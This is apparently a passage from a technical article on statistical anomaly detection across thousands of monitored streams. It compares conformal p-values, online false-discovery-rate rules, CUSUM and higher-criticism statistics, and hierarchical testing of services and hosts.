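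The procedure can flag k streams only if 1/(n + 1) is at most kq/m. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026), a study of gene editing, derives from this that flagging a single case requires n to be at least m/q − 1. Flagging one stream among 10,000 at a target of 10% therefore requires 99,999 normal examples. A metric recorded once a minute would need 69 days without a fault to supply them. If each stream has only 1,000 examples, no alert is possible unless at least 100 streams exceed all their normal examples in the same minute.

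A better detector cannot remove this limit. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) considers 1,000 tests, 1,000 normal examples and a target of 10%, where at least ten p-values have to be small at once. If the batch contains ten anomalies, a perfect detector finds them all. If it contains five, the same detector finds 3.1% of them on average, and only because ordinary observations sometimes also get very small p-values. Above the limit, the choice of detector matters, but standard measures of detector quality can be misleading. Two detectors can separate anomalies from normal cases equally well overall, across the full range of thresholds, and still differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they find, because only performance at very low false positive rates counts.

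The method keeps the share of false alerts within the target when there are enough anomalies. In a test by Hennhöfer and colleagues on the Shuttle dataset, a public benchmark, the software used 1,000 normal examples and a target of 20%. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alerts were false. With these settings, anomalies can trigger alerts on their own only if they make up at least 0.5% of the batch, so a single faulty stream among 10,000 (0.01%) cannot.

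A team could collect examples faster by pooling them across streams, since ten thousand streams produce 100,000 values in ten minutes. But pooling is valid only if the scores of all healthy streams follow the same distribution. A shared set of examples also makes the p-values dependent, because an unusual set shifts them all in the same direction. According to *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), this is the positive kind of dependence, under which Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid.

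A more serious difficulty is that the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of examples a team might have collected. A monitoring system uses one set for weeks, and if that set contains no very high scores, the error rate is too high throughout. At the smallest possible p-value, one set in ten gives a false positive rate more than 2.3 times the nominal one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proposes adjusted p-values that keep the FDR below its target for at least 90% of sets. One such adjustment raises the smallest p-value to about 4.6/n, according to a formula in Hennhöfer and Preisach's paper. Flagging one stream among 10,000 then takes about 460,000 normal examples instead of 100,000.

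Conformal p-values require new data to be interchangeable with the normal examples, but Hennhöfer and colleagues also note that data collected over time often are not. If only the mix of conditions has shifted, for example towards busier hours, their software can give more weight to examples that resemble the present. With this weighting, the usual proof for Benjamini-Hochberg no longer applies, and an exact guarantee needs a different selection procedure. The software can also fit a smooth curve to the normal scores, which allows arbitrarily small p-values from few examples. But this method offers no guarantee, because the smallest p-values depend on the shape of the curve beyond the data, as they do with the bell curve.

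### Budgets for an endless sequence of tests

*Online* FDR rules treat all tests as one endless sequence instead of starting over every minute. Before test t, the rule sets a threshold α(t) that depends only on earlier results, and the software raises an alert if the p-value is at or below α(t). The rule guarantees that, at any time, the FDR over all alerts so far is at most q.

Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the first such rule in 2008 and called it *alpha-investing*. It starts with an error budget, spends some on each test and earns some back with each alert. An alert can earn budget because the FDR is a share. The expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the thresholds used so far. The software divides this limit by the number of alerts, so each new alert increases the divisor.

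LORD, one of the standard rules, keeps the sum of all thresholds at or below q times the number of alerts, counting at least one. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) gives the formula for its usual version, LORD++. In slightly different notation, it is

α(t) = w₀·g(t) + (q − w₀)·g(t − ρ₁) + q·[g(t − ρ₂) + g(t − ρ₃) + …].

The initial budget w₀ is smaller than q, and ρⱼ is the time of alert j. The values g(1), g(2), g(3), … never increase and add up to 1, so the rule spreads w₀ over all future tests. The first alert adds a budget of q − w₀, and each later alert adds q. For each alert, g is zero for tests up to and including that alert. A common choice is to make g(t) proportional to log(max(t, 2)) / (t·e^√(log t)).

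SAFFRON, another standard rule, spends less on tests that look promising. It sets a cut-off λ, usually 1/2, and counts only tests with p-values above λ as using up the budget:

α(t) = the smaller of λ and (1 − λ) × {w₀·g(s₀) + (q − w₀)·g(s₁) + q·[g(s₂) + g(s₃) + …]}.

Here s₀ is 1 plus the number of earlier tests with p-values above λ, and sⱼ is the same count starting after alert j, or zero if alert j has not happened yet. Real anomalies rarely have p-values above 1/2, so a sequence with many anomalies uses up its budget slowly. Half of the unchanged cases also have p-values too low to be counted, and the factor 1 − λ compensates for this.

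### Why these rules stop raising alerts

*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) examines why such rules do badly in monitoring. Anomalies usually make up less than 1% of the tests, but SAFFRON improves on LORD only when they are very common, typically more than half of all tests. Also, nothing raises the threshold during long stretches without alerts, so it keeps falling until the rule can no longer detect anything, a problem statisticians call *alpha-death*.

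The threshold falls quickly when there are no alerts. Suppose q is 10%, w₀ is 5%, and LORD tests one metric every minute with the choice of g above. The first threshold is about 0.3%. After a day without an alert it is about 1.3 in a million, and after a year about 2.6 in a billion. With conformal p-values, even 100,000 normal examples only keep the threshold above the smallest possible p-value for about three and a half hours. After that, the software can never raise an alert, however severe the fault, because only an alert would raise the threshold.

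The FDR guarantee itself causes alpha-death. On a stream that never changes, the FDR is the chance of any false alarm so far. To keep it at or below 10% forever, at least nine in ten such streams must never raise a false alarm, however long testing continues. With independent tests, this is possible only if the thresholds shrink towards zero, so a different formula for spending the budget cannot prevent alpha-death.

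The opposite failure, called *piggybacking*, can occur after a series of alerts, when the accumulated rewards make the threshold so loose that a run of false alarms follows. *Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026), which applies online rules to Covid-19 data, lists both piggybacking and alpha-death as known weaknesses.

### How forgetting old alerts changes the guarantee

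Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues proposed in 2017 to count old alerts less. Each alert starts with a weight of 1, and each further test multiplies that weight by a number δ slightly below 1. The *decaying-memory FDR* is the expected value of the total weight of false alerts divided by the total weight of all alerts, or by 1 if that total is less than 1. But under their rule, the threshold still fell towards zero after an alert. They suggested pausing the tests when the threshold became too low, which would leave a stream unmonitored even during a severe fault.

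Rebjock and colleagues found that the new measure permits a threshold that never falls below a fixed minimum. One version of their rule is

α(t) = w₀·max(g(t), 1 − δ) + (q − w₀)·[δ^(t−ρ₁)·g(t − ρ₁) + δ^(t−ρ₂)·g(t − ρ₂) + …].

The threshold is always at least w₀(1 − δ), however long ago the last alert was. With w₀ = 5% and δ = 0.99, this minimum is 0.0005, and 2,000 normal examples are enough to get a conformal p-value that small.

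But the new guarantee is much weaker. At a threshold of 0.0005, a healthy stream raises a false alarm about once in 2,000 tests, or every 33 hours at one test a minute. If 10,000 healthy streams each have their own budget, they raise about five false alarms a minute. Every alert is false, yet the decaying-memory FDR of each stream averages only about 5%, because the measure divides by at least 1. Sixty-nine tests after a lone false alarm, the alarm's weight has fallen to one half, so the measured false share is 50% even though the only alert so far was false. Later it falls almost to zero.

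The memory lasts roughly 1/(1 − δ) tests, and on a healthy stream the rule allows about w₀ false alarms in that time. An operator can therefore choose δ to match a target rate of false alarms. For one false alarm a year on a stream tested once a minute, the memory has to last about 18 days. Choosing δ this way amounts to setting an average run length, which designers of control charts specify directly.

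A fleet could also run all its tests as a single sequence, but at 10,000 tests a minute and a δ of 0.99, the memory of an alert lasts less than a second. If the memory is to last a day, the minimum threshold is about 3.5 in a billion. The whole fleet then has one false alarm in 20 days, but the system catches only about 3% of one-minute faults of four standard deviations. The reward for an alert also goes to whichever streams come next in the list. With a separate budget for each stream, it goes to later tests of the stream that raised the alert, where a lasting fault would show up again.

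### What the experiments found

To test their rules, Rebjock and colleagues simulated sequences of 20,000 observations, with 100 sequences for each share of anomalies from 1 in 10,000 to 90%. They drew anomalies from a wider bell curve than normal observations, set the target to 10% and δ to 0.99, and computed exact p-values. As anomalies became rarer, LORD and SAFFRON found almost none of them, and their precision looked high only because they raised hardly any alerts. The versions with decaying memory still found a substantial share of the anomalies and kept the decaying-memory FDR under control, but their ordinary precision fell, as the minimum threshold implies. At the lowest share, a sequence contains two anomalies on average, while a threshold of 0.0005 alone produces about ten false alarms.

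Another simulation compared the rules with a fixed threshold on the p-value. The decaying-memory rules traded precision against detection about as well as the fixed threshold, and the older rules did worse over part of the range. Rebjock and colleagues therefore see the benefit as letting users choose a target without labelled data, rather than as better detection. This benefit is limited when anomalies are rare, because the target then applies to a measure that can be far from the actual share of false alerts.

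They also used the Server Machine Dataset, which contains server measurements in which 4.16% of time points are anomalous. Neither the old nor the new rules met the ordinary FDR target exactly, but both came much closer on the decaying-memory measure. The new rules found more anomalies than the old ones at strict targets, and also when both had the same actual share of false alerts.

Part of the error probably comes from the p-values. Rebjock and colleagues assumed a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the preceding points, and they acknowledge that this ignores dependence over time. The dataset has labels for time points but not for individual metrics, so they used the smallest p-value among all the metrics at each time point, without correcting for multiple comparisons. With 20 independent metrics, the smallest p-value is below 0.001 about 2% of the time when nothing has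 changed, 20 times as often as it should be. The dataset is also a poor test of the paper's main idea, because anomalies are common enough in it for the older rules to keep raising alerts. Rebjock and colleagues make this criticism of public benchmarks in general. They also leave open how to choose δ.

The theory covers dependence over time if each p-value depends only on the previous L p-values. The rule then waits L tests before it adds the reward for an alert. For a metric averaged over the last hour and tested every minute, L would be 59, so the threshold would not loosen until an hour after the alert. The guarantee then applies to a different ratio, the expected weight of false alerts divided by the sum of a small constant and the expected weight of all alerts. Protecting against every kind of dependence would require dividing the thresholds by a sum that grows without limit, which would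 bring alpha-death back.

### Newer rules

Several recent rules replace p-values with *e-values*, non-negative measures of evidence that average at most one when nothing has changed. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts LORD and SAFFRON to use e-values, and *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) combines e-values with Rebjock and colleagues' decaying-memory thresholds.

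*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) starts from a simpler rule called LOND, which sets the threshold α(t) to q·g(t) times one more than the number of earlier alerts. With e-values, the software raises an alert when the e-value is at least 1/α(t), and the guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests. Xu and colleagues work out which alerts would remain justified for every possible set of unchanged cases. They prove that the resulting thresholds are never lower than LOND's and are sometimes higher. The computation for each decision grows with the square of the number of past tests, which is impractical for long sequences. They therefore also developed a faster variant whose computation grows only with the logarithm of that number.

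The new rules give a stricter guarantee than the usual one because they limit the expected value of the highest share of false alerts ever reached. On a healthy stream, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore again at most q. They also make better use of the budget, but alpha-death remains a problem.

*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing* instead uses the results of past investigations. LORD deducts from the budget for every test, although only tests of unchanged streams can cause false alarms. Once engineers confirm that an anomaly was real, the paper's method can return the amount used on that test to the budget. This is most useful when anomalies are common. If only one test in 10,000 finds a real anomaly, nearly all of the budget is used on unchanged streams, so there is little to return.

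## Testing the whole fleet first and its parts afterwards

The procedures described so far test each stream separately, so at least one stream has to deviate strongly before they raise an alert. But many faults move a lot of streams a little, as when a slow database delays every server that uses it. A test on the sum of the streams can detect such a fault and replaces thousands of tests with one. It doesn't show which streams have changed, so the team then has to search the parts.

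### The sum and the largest value

Suppose the team monitors 10,000 independent streams with normally distributed noise, each measured in units of its own standard deviation. Dividing their total by √10,000 = 100 gives their *standardised sum*, which also has a standard deviation of 1. If the team tests only for high values and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.64 for the sum and 4.4 (the Bonferroni threshold) for the largest single stream.

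| Change | Movement of the standardised sum | Chance that the sum crosses 1.64 | Chance that a changed stream crosses 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stream by 6 | 0.06 | 6% | 94% |
| All 10,000 streams by 0.1 | 10 | Almost 100% | 8% |
| 200 streams by 1.5 | 3 | 91% | 30% |
| 50 streams by 2 | 1 | 26% | 32% |

The single large change barely shows in the sum, because the sum also includes the noise of 9,999 other streams. The largest value increases very little when thousands of streams shift together.

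The difference grows when the tests run every minute. For one false alarm a week, the threshold is 3.7 for the sum and 5.6 for each stream. If 200 streams shift by 1.5 and stay there, the sum crosses its threshold in about four minutes on average, while the first of the 200 streams to cross its own takes about four hours.

A team that doesn't know which kind of fault to expect can run both tests and split the allowed false-alarm probability equally between them. The thresholds rise only to 1.96 and 4.6. Together, the tests detect a single stream shifted by 6 in 92% of cases, compared with 94% for the better-suited test alone. They detect 200 streams shifted by 1.5 in at least 85% of cases, compared with 91%. Neither test is good at finding 50 streams shifted by 2, which requires a different kind of statistic.

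### What a correct grouping gains

Suppose the 200 streams that shifted by 1.5 all belong to one service, and the fleet consists of 50 services of that size. The service's standardised sum rises by 200 × 1.5/√200 = 21, while the threshold for testing 50 services is only 3.1. If each of its streams shifted by only 0.3, the service's sum would still rise by 4.2 and cross the threshold in 88% of cases. A test on the whole fleet's sum would detect this smaller shift in only 15% of cases.

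Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, measured a similar gain by simulating 625 sensors on a square grid. A signal appeared at one point and faded with distance, noticeably affecting about ten sensors. A procedure that used the shape of the signal detected it after 25.6 observations on average, compared with 78.3 for one that ignored the sensors' positions. However, the first procedure used the correct shape. Xie and Siegmund note that the scientific basis for such a shape is often modest, and they leave open how much of the gain would remain if the shape were wrong. They suggest running both kinds of procedure side by side.

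For a fleet, the equivalent mistake is to group the streams wrongly. If the 200 changed streams are spread evenly over the 50 groups, each group contains four of them and its sum moves by only 0.4. The chance that any group crosses its threshold is about 17%, lower than for either test without groups. Smaller mistakes matter less. If the faulty service is split between two groups, each with 100 of its streams and 100 unrelated ones, both sums still move by 10.6.

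Streams that fail together should share a group, which could plausibly be defined by service, data centre, hardware or software version, for example. Trying several groupings raises the threshold only slightly, from 3.1 for one grouping of 50 groups to 3.5 for five such groupings, which require 250 tests.

The team must choose the groups before it looks at the data, though. If an engineer picks the 200 highest of 10,000 healthy streams as a group, the group's standardised sum is about 34, more than the real fault produced.

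### Opposite changes and shared noise

Opposite changes cancel in a sum, so testing the sum can miss a fault. If a faulty load balancer moves traffic from one half of a service's servers to the other, 100 streams may rise by 1.5 and 100 fall by 1.5, leaving the service's sum unchanged. Meta deliberately uses this cancellation to discard changes that only move work from one subroutine to another.

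Adding the squares of the measurements avoids the problem. For 200 healthy streams, the total of the squares averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. The faulty load balancer adds 200 × 1.5² = 450, which is 22.5 standard deviations. But a sum of squares is poor at detecting small changes that all go in the same direction. A shift of 0.1 in all 10,000 streams moves the fleet's sum of squares by 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 10 for the ordinary sum.

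Correlation is a more common problem. Dividing by √200 gives the service's sum a standard deviation of 1 only if the streams are independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation is 9, and the movement of 21 is only 2.4 standard deviations. For the fleet of 10,000, the standard deviation is 63, so the shift of 0.1 in every stream is too small to detect. A team can set the right threshold by measuring the sum's variation in past data. This prevents the false alarms, but it restores the lost sensitivity only if the team can also measure the shared influence and subtract it.

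### Adding up evidence over time

A lasting fault leaves evidence in many successive measurements, which a test of only the latest minute ignores. A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a running total of how far a stream's measurements exceed a reference value, reset to zero whenever it would become negative. For measurements X in standard deviations and a shift μ₀ that the team wants to detect, it is

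Rₜ = max(0, Rₜ₋₁ + μ₀Xₜ − μ₀²/2).

With μ₀ = 1, each measurement adds X − 0.5 to the total. On a healthy stream, the total tends to fall back to zero. After a shift of 1, it rises by 0.5 per measurement on average.

Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed adding up the CUSUMs of all N streams and raising an alarm when

R₁,ₜ + R₂,ₜ + … + R_N,ₜ ≥ b,

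where b is chosen to give the desired average run length. The software has to remember only one number per stream, and the streams don't have to change at the same time. Mei proved that the delay is asymptotically the shortest possible for every combination of changed streams. But this result describes ever rarer false alarms in a fleet of fixed size, and a large fleet can be far from that limit. With 10,000 streams, μ₀ = 1 and an average run length of 5,000, b is 5,640. Almost all of this total comes from the random fluctuations of healthy streams, while a single faulty stream adds only about 0.5 per measurement.

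Xie and Siegmund reduced the contribution of streams that look normal. For each stream n and each recent period of w measurements, let Zₙ be the sum of the measurements divided by √w, or zero if the sum is negative. Their *mixture procedure* raises an alarm when, for any w,

Σ log(1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(Zₙ²/2)) ≥ b.

The sum runs over all streams, and p₀ is a guess at the share of them that a fault will affect. If p₀ is 1, each stream contributes Zₙ²/2, so a stream at 5 standard deviations counts 25 times as much as one at 1. If p₀ is 0.01, that ratio is about 1,200.

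The guess does not have to be accurate, and in their simulations a value too high did less harm than one too low. They also ran two versions at once, with p₀ at 0.02 and 0.33, and split the error budget between them. When one stream in 400 shifted by 1.5, the pair took 17.8 observations to detect the shift, compared with 23.3 for a single version with p₀ at 0.1.

Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, replaced each term of the mixture with

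log(1 + p₀(λ·exp(Zₙ²/4) − 1)), where λ = 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83.

Chan derived this score from changes that are only just detectable, and recommends a p₀ of about 1/√N when false alarms do not have to be extremely rare. The same idea improves Mei's sum, by transforming each CUSUM before adding it. Chan compared the methods on 10,000 simulated streams with an average run length of 5,000. Some of the streams shifted by one standard deviation, and the table shows the average number of observations until the alarm:

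| Streams changed | Largest single stream | Mei's sum | Mei's sum with transformed CUSUMs | Chan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 39.7 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Chan's score is fastest or tied for fastest in every row except the first. In that row, the largest single stream is five observations faster, which is little more than the simulation's standard error of up to four.

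Chan also proved that no method can do much better, and that the shortest possible delay depends on the number of changed streams in three ways. If fewer streams change than the logarithm of the average run length, the delay is roughly that logarithm divided by the number of changed streams, apart from a factor that depends on the size of the shift. If more streams change, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the fleet's size. If the number of changed streams exceeds roughly the square root of the product of N and the logarithm of the run length, the first observation after the change can be enough to detect it. For 10,000 streams and a run length of 5,000, these boundaries are at about 9 and 290 changed streams, but they are only rough guides because the theorems describe very large fleets.

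These scores need more computation than Mei's sum because the software must store past measurements and examine many values of w. Liu and colleagues consider Xie and Siegmund's procedure infeasible for monitoring large fleets over long periods. Chan reduces the work by examining every short period but only a few long ones. A team can instead shrink the CUSUMs before adding them, as in Chan's transformed version or the methods of Liu and colleagues. In Chan's simulations, the transformed version removed most of the delay for a single changed stream and still stored only one number per stream.

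### Counting moderate deviations

*Higher criticism* is another way to find faults that are too small for the largest-value test and affect too few streams for the sum. The name comes from John Tukey, who told students in 1976 about a psychologist who had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed the idea. For n tests at significance level α, the statistic is

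HC(α) = √n × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The psychologist's result gives −0.4, and Tukey regarded values of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect somewhere.

Counting the streams that exceed three standard deviations helps detect the fault that shifts 50 streams by 2 standard deviations. On average, about 13.5 of 10,000 healthy streams exceed that threshold by chance, and the fault adds about 8 more. An alarm that goes off at 21 or more streams has a false positive rate of 3.5% and catches the fault in about 56% of cases. Testing the sum of all streams catches it in 26% of cases, and testing the largest value catches it in 32%, even though both tests have a slightly higher false positive rate.

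Donoho and Jin showed that, for small shifts, the best level at which to count is about twice the size of the shift. Few changed streams get that far, but an even smaller share of healthy ones do. Since a team doesn't know the size of the shift in advance, Donoho and Jin use the highest value of HC(α) over a range of levels. They proved that, in a very large fleet, this method finds any fault that a test designed for that fault's exact size and extent could find.

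Their theory also shows when counting is worthwhile. Suppose n^(1−β) of n streams shift by √(2r·log n), with β between 1/2 and 1. Higher criticism detects the change if r exceeds

- β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for larger β.

The largest-value test needs the second limit throughout, as does the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when a team uses it only to decide whether anything has changed. For 10,000 streams, higher criticism therefore has an advantage when between 10 and 100 streams change. With 30 changed streams, higher criticism can detect shifts as small as 1.55 standard deviations, a modest improvement on 1.68 for the largest-value test. When more than 100 streams change, the ordinary sum is also effective.

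Searching over all levels works less well under continuous monitoring, because the smallest p-value alone makes the highest HC value exceed 4.2 in 5% of healthy batches. For one false alarm a week at one batch a minute, the threshold would have to be about 100. Only an extremely small p-value could reach that, so the statistic would do little more than test the stream with the smallest p-value. A team can avoid most of this problem by ignoring levels at which it expects less than one false alarm per batch, or by fixing a single level in advance. Correlation also makes the count vary far more than the formula assumes.

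### From the fleet to a service and its hosts

All these statistics test only whether something in the fleet has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that such global detectors can raise an alarm sooner because they don't have to identify which streams to report. Identifying the changed streams can require more evidence, and a tree of tests is one way to look for it.

Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology*, introduced a general method for limiting the false discovery rate in a tree of tests. Tests with the same parent form a *family*. The method applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately to each family, but only if the family's parent test was significant.

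Suppose the fleet has 50 services with 200 hosts each and one stream per host, and all the hosts of one service shift by 1.5. With a target q of 5%, the procedure works as follows:

1. **Services.** The software calculates a p-value from each service's standardised sum and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the 50 p-values. The faulty service's sum has moved by 21, so it easily meets the strictest limit of 0.001.
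2. **Hosts.** The software applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the 200 hosts of that service, again at 5%. It flags about 42 of them. It does not test the hosts of services that it did not flag.

The software has run 250 tests instead of 10,000. Benjamini-Hochberg on all 10,000 hosts at once would have only about a one-in-three chance of flagging any host, because its limit for the smallest p-value is 0.000005 instead of 0.00025.

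The tree could also have a test of the whole fleet at the top, but the software should test the services regardless of that test's result, because the fleet's sum can miss a fault that a service's own sum would catch, as with the shift of 0.3. A fleet test is more useful as an additional alarm with its own share of the error budget.

The same dilution can happen within a service. One host shifted by 6 moves the service's sum by only 0.4, so the software would almost never flag the service or look at its hosts. *Simes' method* avoids this by calculating the service's p-value from the p-values of its k hosts, sorted from smallest to largest:

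p = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × k/j, for j from 1 to k.

A host shifted by 6 typically has a p-value of about one in a billion, so Simes' method gives the service a p-value of at most 200 times that, far below 0.001. But it would usually miss the service whose hosts all shift by 1.5. To cover both cases, the team can calculate both p-values and use twice the smaller one.

### What the guarantee covers

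Limiting errors to 5% within each family does not limit them to 5% overall. *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, by Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), describes three ways to count, which Yekutieli had distinguished:

| Findings counted | Limit for q = 5% in this tree |
|---|---|
| One level, such as the flagged services | 5% for the services |
| The full tree, with services and hosts together | Typically about 15% |
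| Outer nodes, which are flagged entries with nothing flagged below them | 20% to 29% |

The figure for the full tree, typically three times the level q used within families, comes from Sankaran's documentation of software for the method. For outer nodes, *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) gives the bound 2 × D × q × δ, where D is the depth of the tree (2 for services and hosts) and δ is usually near 1 and never above 1.44.

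A team can also calculate a limit for the hosts after the tests. If the software has tested f families and flagged d hosts, the limit is

1.44 × q × (d + f)/(d + 1),

according to Bichat, Plassais and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies Has No Effect*. In the example, d is 42 and f is 2 (the services and one set of hosts), so the limit is 7.4%. If the software had flagged 20 services with one host each, it would be 14%. Bichat and colleagues found that the published software had left out the factor 1.44, so its stated error rates were too low.

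Lynch and Guo (2016) note in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* that Yekutieli's guarantee is proven only for independent p-values. A service's p-value is not independent of its hosts' p-values if the software calculates both from the same measurements. With Simes' method, for example, a falsely flagged service always has at least one falsely flagged host, because the host p-value that made the service significant is also low enough to flag that host. If the fault lasts into the next minute, the team can avoid this by selecting services with one minute's data and testing their hosts with the next minute's. If the data from successive minutes are independent, a healthy service flagged in the first test then has only a 5% chance of a false alarm among its hosts.

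Lynch and Guo developed procedures that allow some kinds of dependence. In their simulations, the most powerful one found considerably more real effects than Yekutieli's. Bogomolov and colleagues instead developed TreeBH, which uses stricter limits at lower levels of the tree. It multiplies the target for a family by the share of tests that were significant at each level above it. If the software flags one of 50 services, it tests that service's hosts at 5% × 1/50 = 0.1%. The limit for the smallest p-value is then 0.000005, the same as when testing all 10,000 hosts at once. In the example, TreeBH would flag the faulty service but have only a 30% chance of flagging any of its hosts. Flagging the service may be enough, since the fault affects the service as a whole.

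TreeBH keeps the error at every level within its target under certain kinds of dependence, and a stricter version does so under any kind. But the error it limits is an average over families, such as the hosts in each service. Suppose the software correctly flags 40 hosts in one service and wrongly flags one host in another. Only one of the 41 alerts is false, but the false share is 0% in the first service and 100% in the second, so the average is 50%. That average suits a company where each service has its own on-call team, while a central team handling all 41 alerts would care more about the overall share of false alarms.

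### When a tree helps

Published tests of tree methods come mostly from biology, and their results depend on whether real effects follow the tree. Goldstein, Korol and Reiner-Benaim (2014), in *Two-Stage Genome-Wide Search for Epistasis*, looked for pairs of genetic regions that jointly influence gene activity. They first tested widely spaced markers on the chromosomes, then used dense markers only near the significant pairs. In simulations, this detected substantially more real interactions than testing every pair directly, while keeping the false discovery rate at the desired level. Genetic data suit this method because neighbouring markers are strongly correlated, so a coarse scan can show where to look more closely.

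Bichat and colleagues got the opposite result for gut bacteria. They tried one tree based on evolutionary relationships and another based on correlations between the bacteria's abundances. On real datasets, no tree method found significantly more than ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg. Their simulations also favoured the ordinary procedure, but they had chosen the affected bacteria at random, so neither tree could have helped much. The real data are stronger evidence that a plausible tree can be useless. Bacteria can acquire genes from distant relatives, so those that share a trait are not always on the same branch.

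In one set of simulations in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, Yekutieli's procedure detected more effects than a method without top-down testing when the effects were highly concentrated in the tree, and fewer when they were spread out. *More Specific Signal Detection in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a similar trade-off for brain scans, using a different tree procedure. Testing regions first reduced false findings in inactive regions, but it missed weak signals in regions that did not pass the first test.

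An operations team can check its tree of services against past incidents by counting how often the affected hosts belonged to one service. If the hosts in most incidents instead shared a network switch or a software version, the tree would hide those incidents, and the team should group the hosts differently or keep a separate test of the largest single stream.

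## Continuous monitoring of many streams and the limits of false-discovery guarantees

Benjamini-Hochberg limits the share of false alerts in each minute's batch of tests, but operators act whenever an alert arrives, not at a minute chosen in advance. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) below 100% can hold when operators work this way, unless the system has a chance of never raising an alert on a healthy fleet. They propose a weaker guarantee that still holds when the operator acts on the first alert.

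### Why the first alert on a healthy fleet is always false

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that no stream in the fleet ever changes.
2. The system has a finite average run length, so the expected time until its first alert is finite. The first alert therefore arrives sooner or later with probability 1, because any chance of it never arriving would make the expected wait infinite.
3. The operator waits for this alert and acts on it.
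4. Since nothing has changed, every alert at that moment is false. The false share is always 100%, so its expected value, the FDR, is 1.

On a healthy fleet every alert is false, so a longer average run length does not lower the proportion of alerts that are false. If the first alert takes 10 million observations on average instead of 10,000, it comes later but is still false. Waiting for five alerts doesn't lower the proportion either, because all five are false.

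The result describes the worst case. On a fleet with many real faults, the first alert may well be true, but operators rely on the alerts to learn whether they have such a fleet.

### Guarantees at fixed times

A method can limit the FDR at each fixed time and still have a finite average run length. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, developed such a method with hospitals in mind. When a CUSUM chart in a factory crosses its threshold, engineers can stop the machine, repair it and restart the chart at zero. A hospital with a suspiciously high death rate stays open, and its performance may worsen and recover several times. The chart therefore keeps running after an alert, but its value has a ceiling so that it can fall quickly after a recovery. In one example, a stream was abnormal from observation 20 to 60. The chart signalled from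 33 to 66 with the ceiling and from 33 to 86 without it.

At each time, the software calculates the probability that a healthy hospital's chart would be at least as high as the one observed, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to these p-values. If the hospitals are independent and the distribution of their results under normal performance is known, the FDR stays within its target at every fixed time. However, this guarantee uses a generous definition of a false alarm, in which an alert is false only if the hospital has performed normally ever since its chart was last at zero. An alert for a hospital that has recovered still counts as true until its chart returns to zero.

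Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated this method on 100 healthy streams for 400 observations, with a target of 5%. At observations 100, 200 and 400, it flagged at least one stream in 5.1%, 5.4% and 4.7% of the simulations, close to the target. But in 91% of the simulations it flagged a stream at some point, so an operator who acted on the first alert in those simulations would have acted on a false alarm.

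One remedy is to divide the target by the number of observations, which here gives 5%/400 = 0.0125%. The FDR is then at most 5% no matter when the operator acts within the 400 observations. With this correction, only 0.4% of the simulations on healthy streams produced an alert, so the correction is stricter than necessary, which delays the detection of real changes.

### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Their measure, *error over patience*, is the highest possible value of

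FDR at the moment the operator acts / expected monitoring time until then,

over all the times at which streams might change and all the rules by which the operator might decide when to act. If this ratio is at most α, the FDR is at most αB for any rule with an expected duration of at most B.

Suppose a team accepts an FDR of 10% over an expected week of one-minute observations. Then α is 0.1/10,080, or 1 in 100,800. The operator can act on the first alert, wait for the fifth, or stop when the shift ends, and can use the data from every stream to decide.

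This limit also implies an average run length of at least 1/α, or ten weeks. It is stricter than requiring only that average, which would permit many early false alarms. For example, a detector that raised its first false alarm in the first minute half of the time, and after twenty weeks otherwise, would also average ten weeks. Limiting error over patience to α keeps the chance of any alert on a healthy fleet during the first day to at most 1,440/100,800, or 1.4%. Ramdas (2026) discusses this difference in detail in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*.

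The limit is still useful when some streams have changed. If only two streams ever change and the operator waits until the system flags five, at least three of the five flags are false, a share of at least 60%. The expected wait must therefore be at least 60% of ten weeks, or six weeks.

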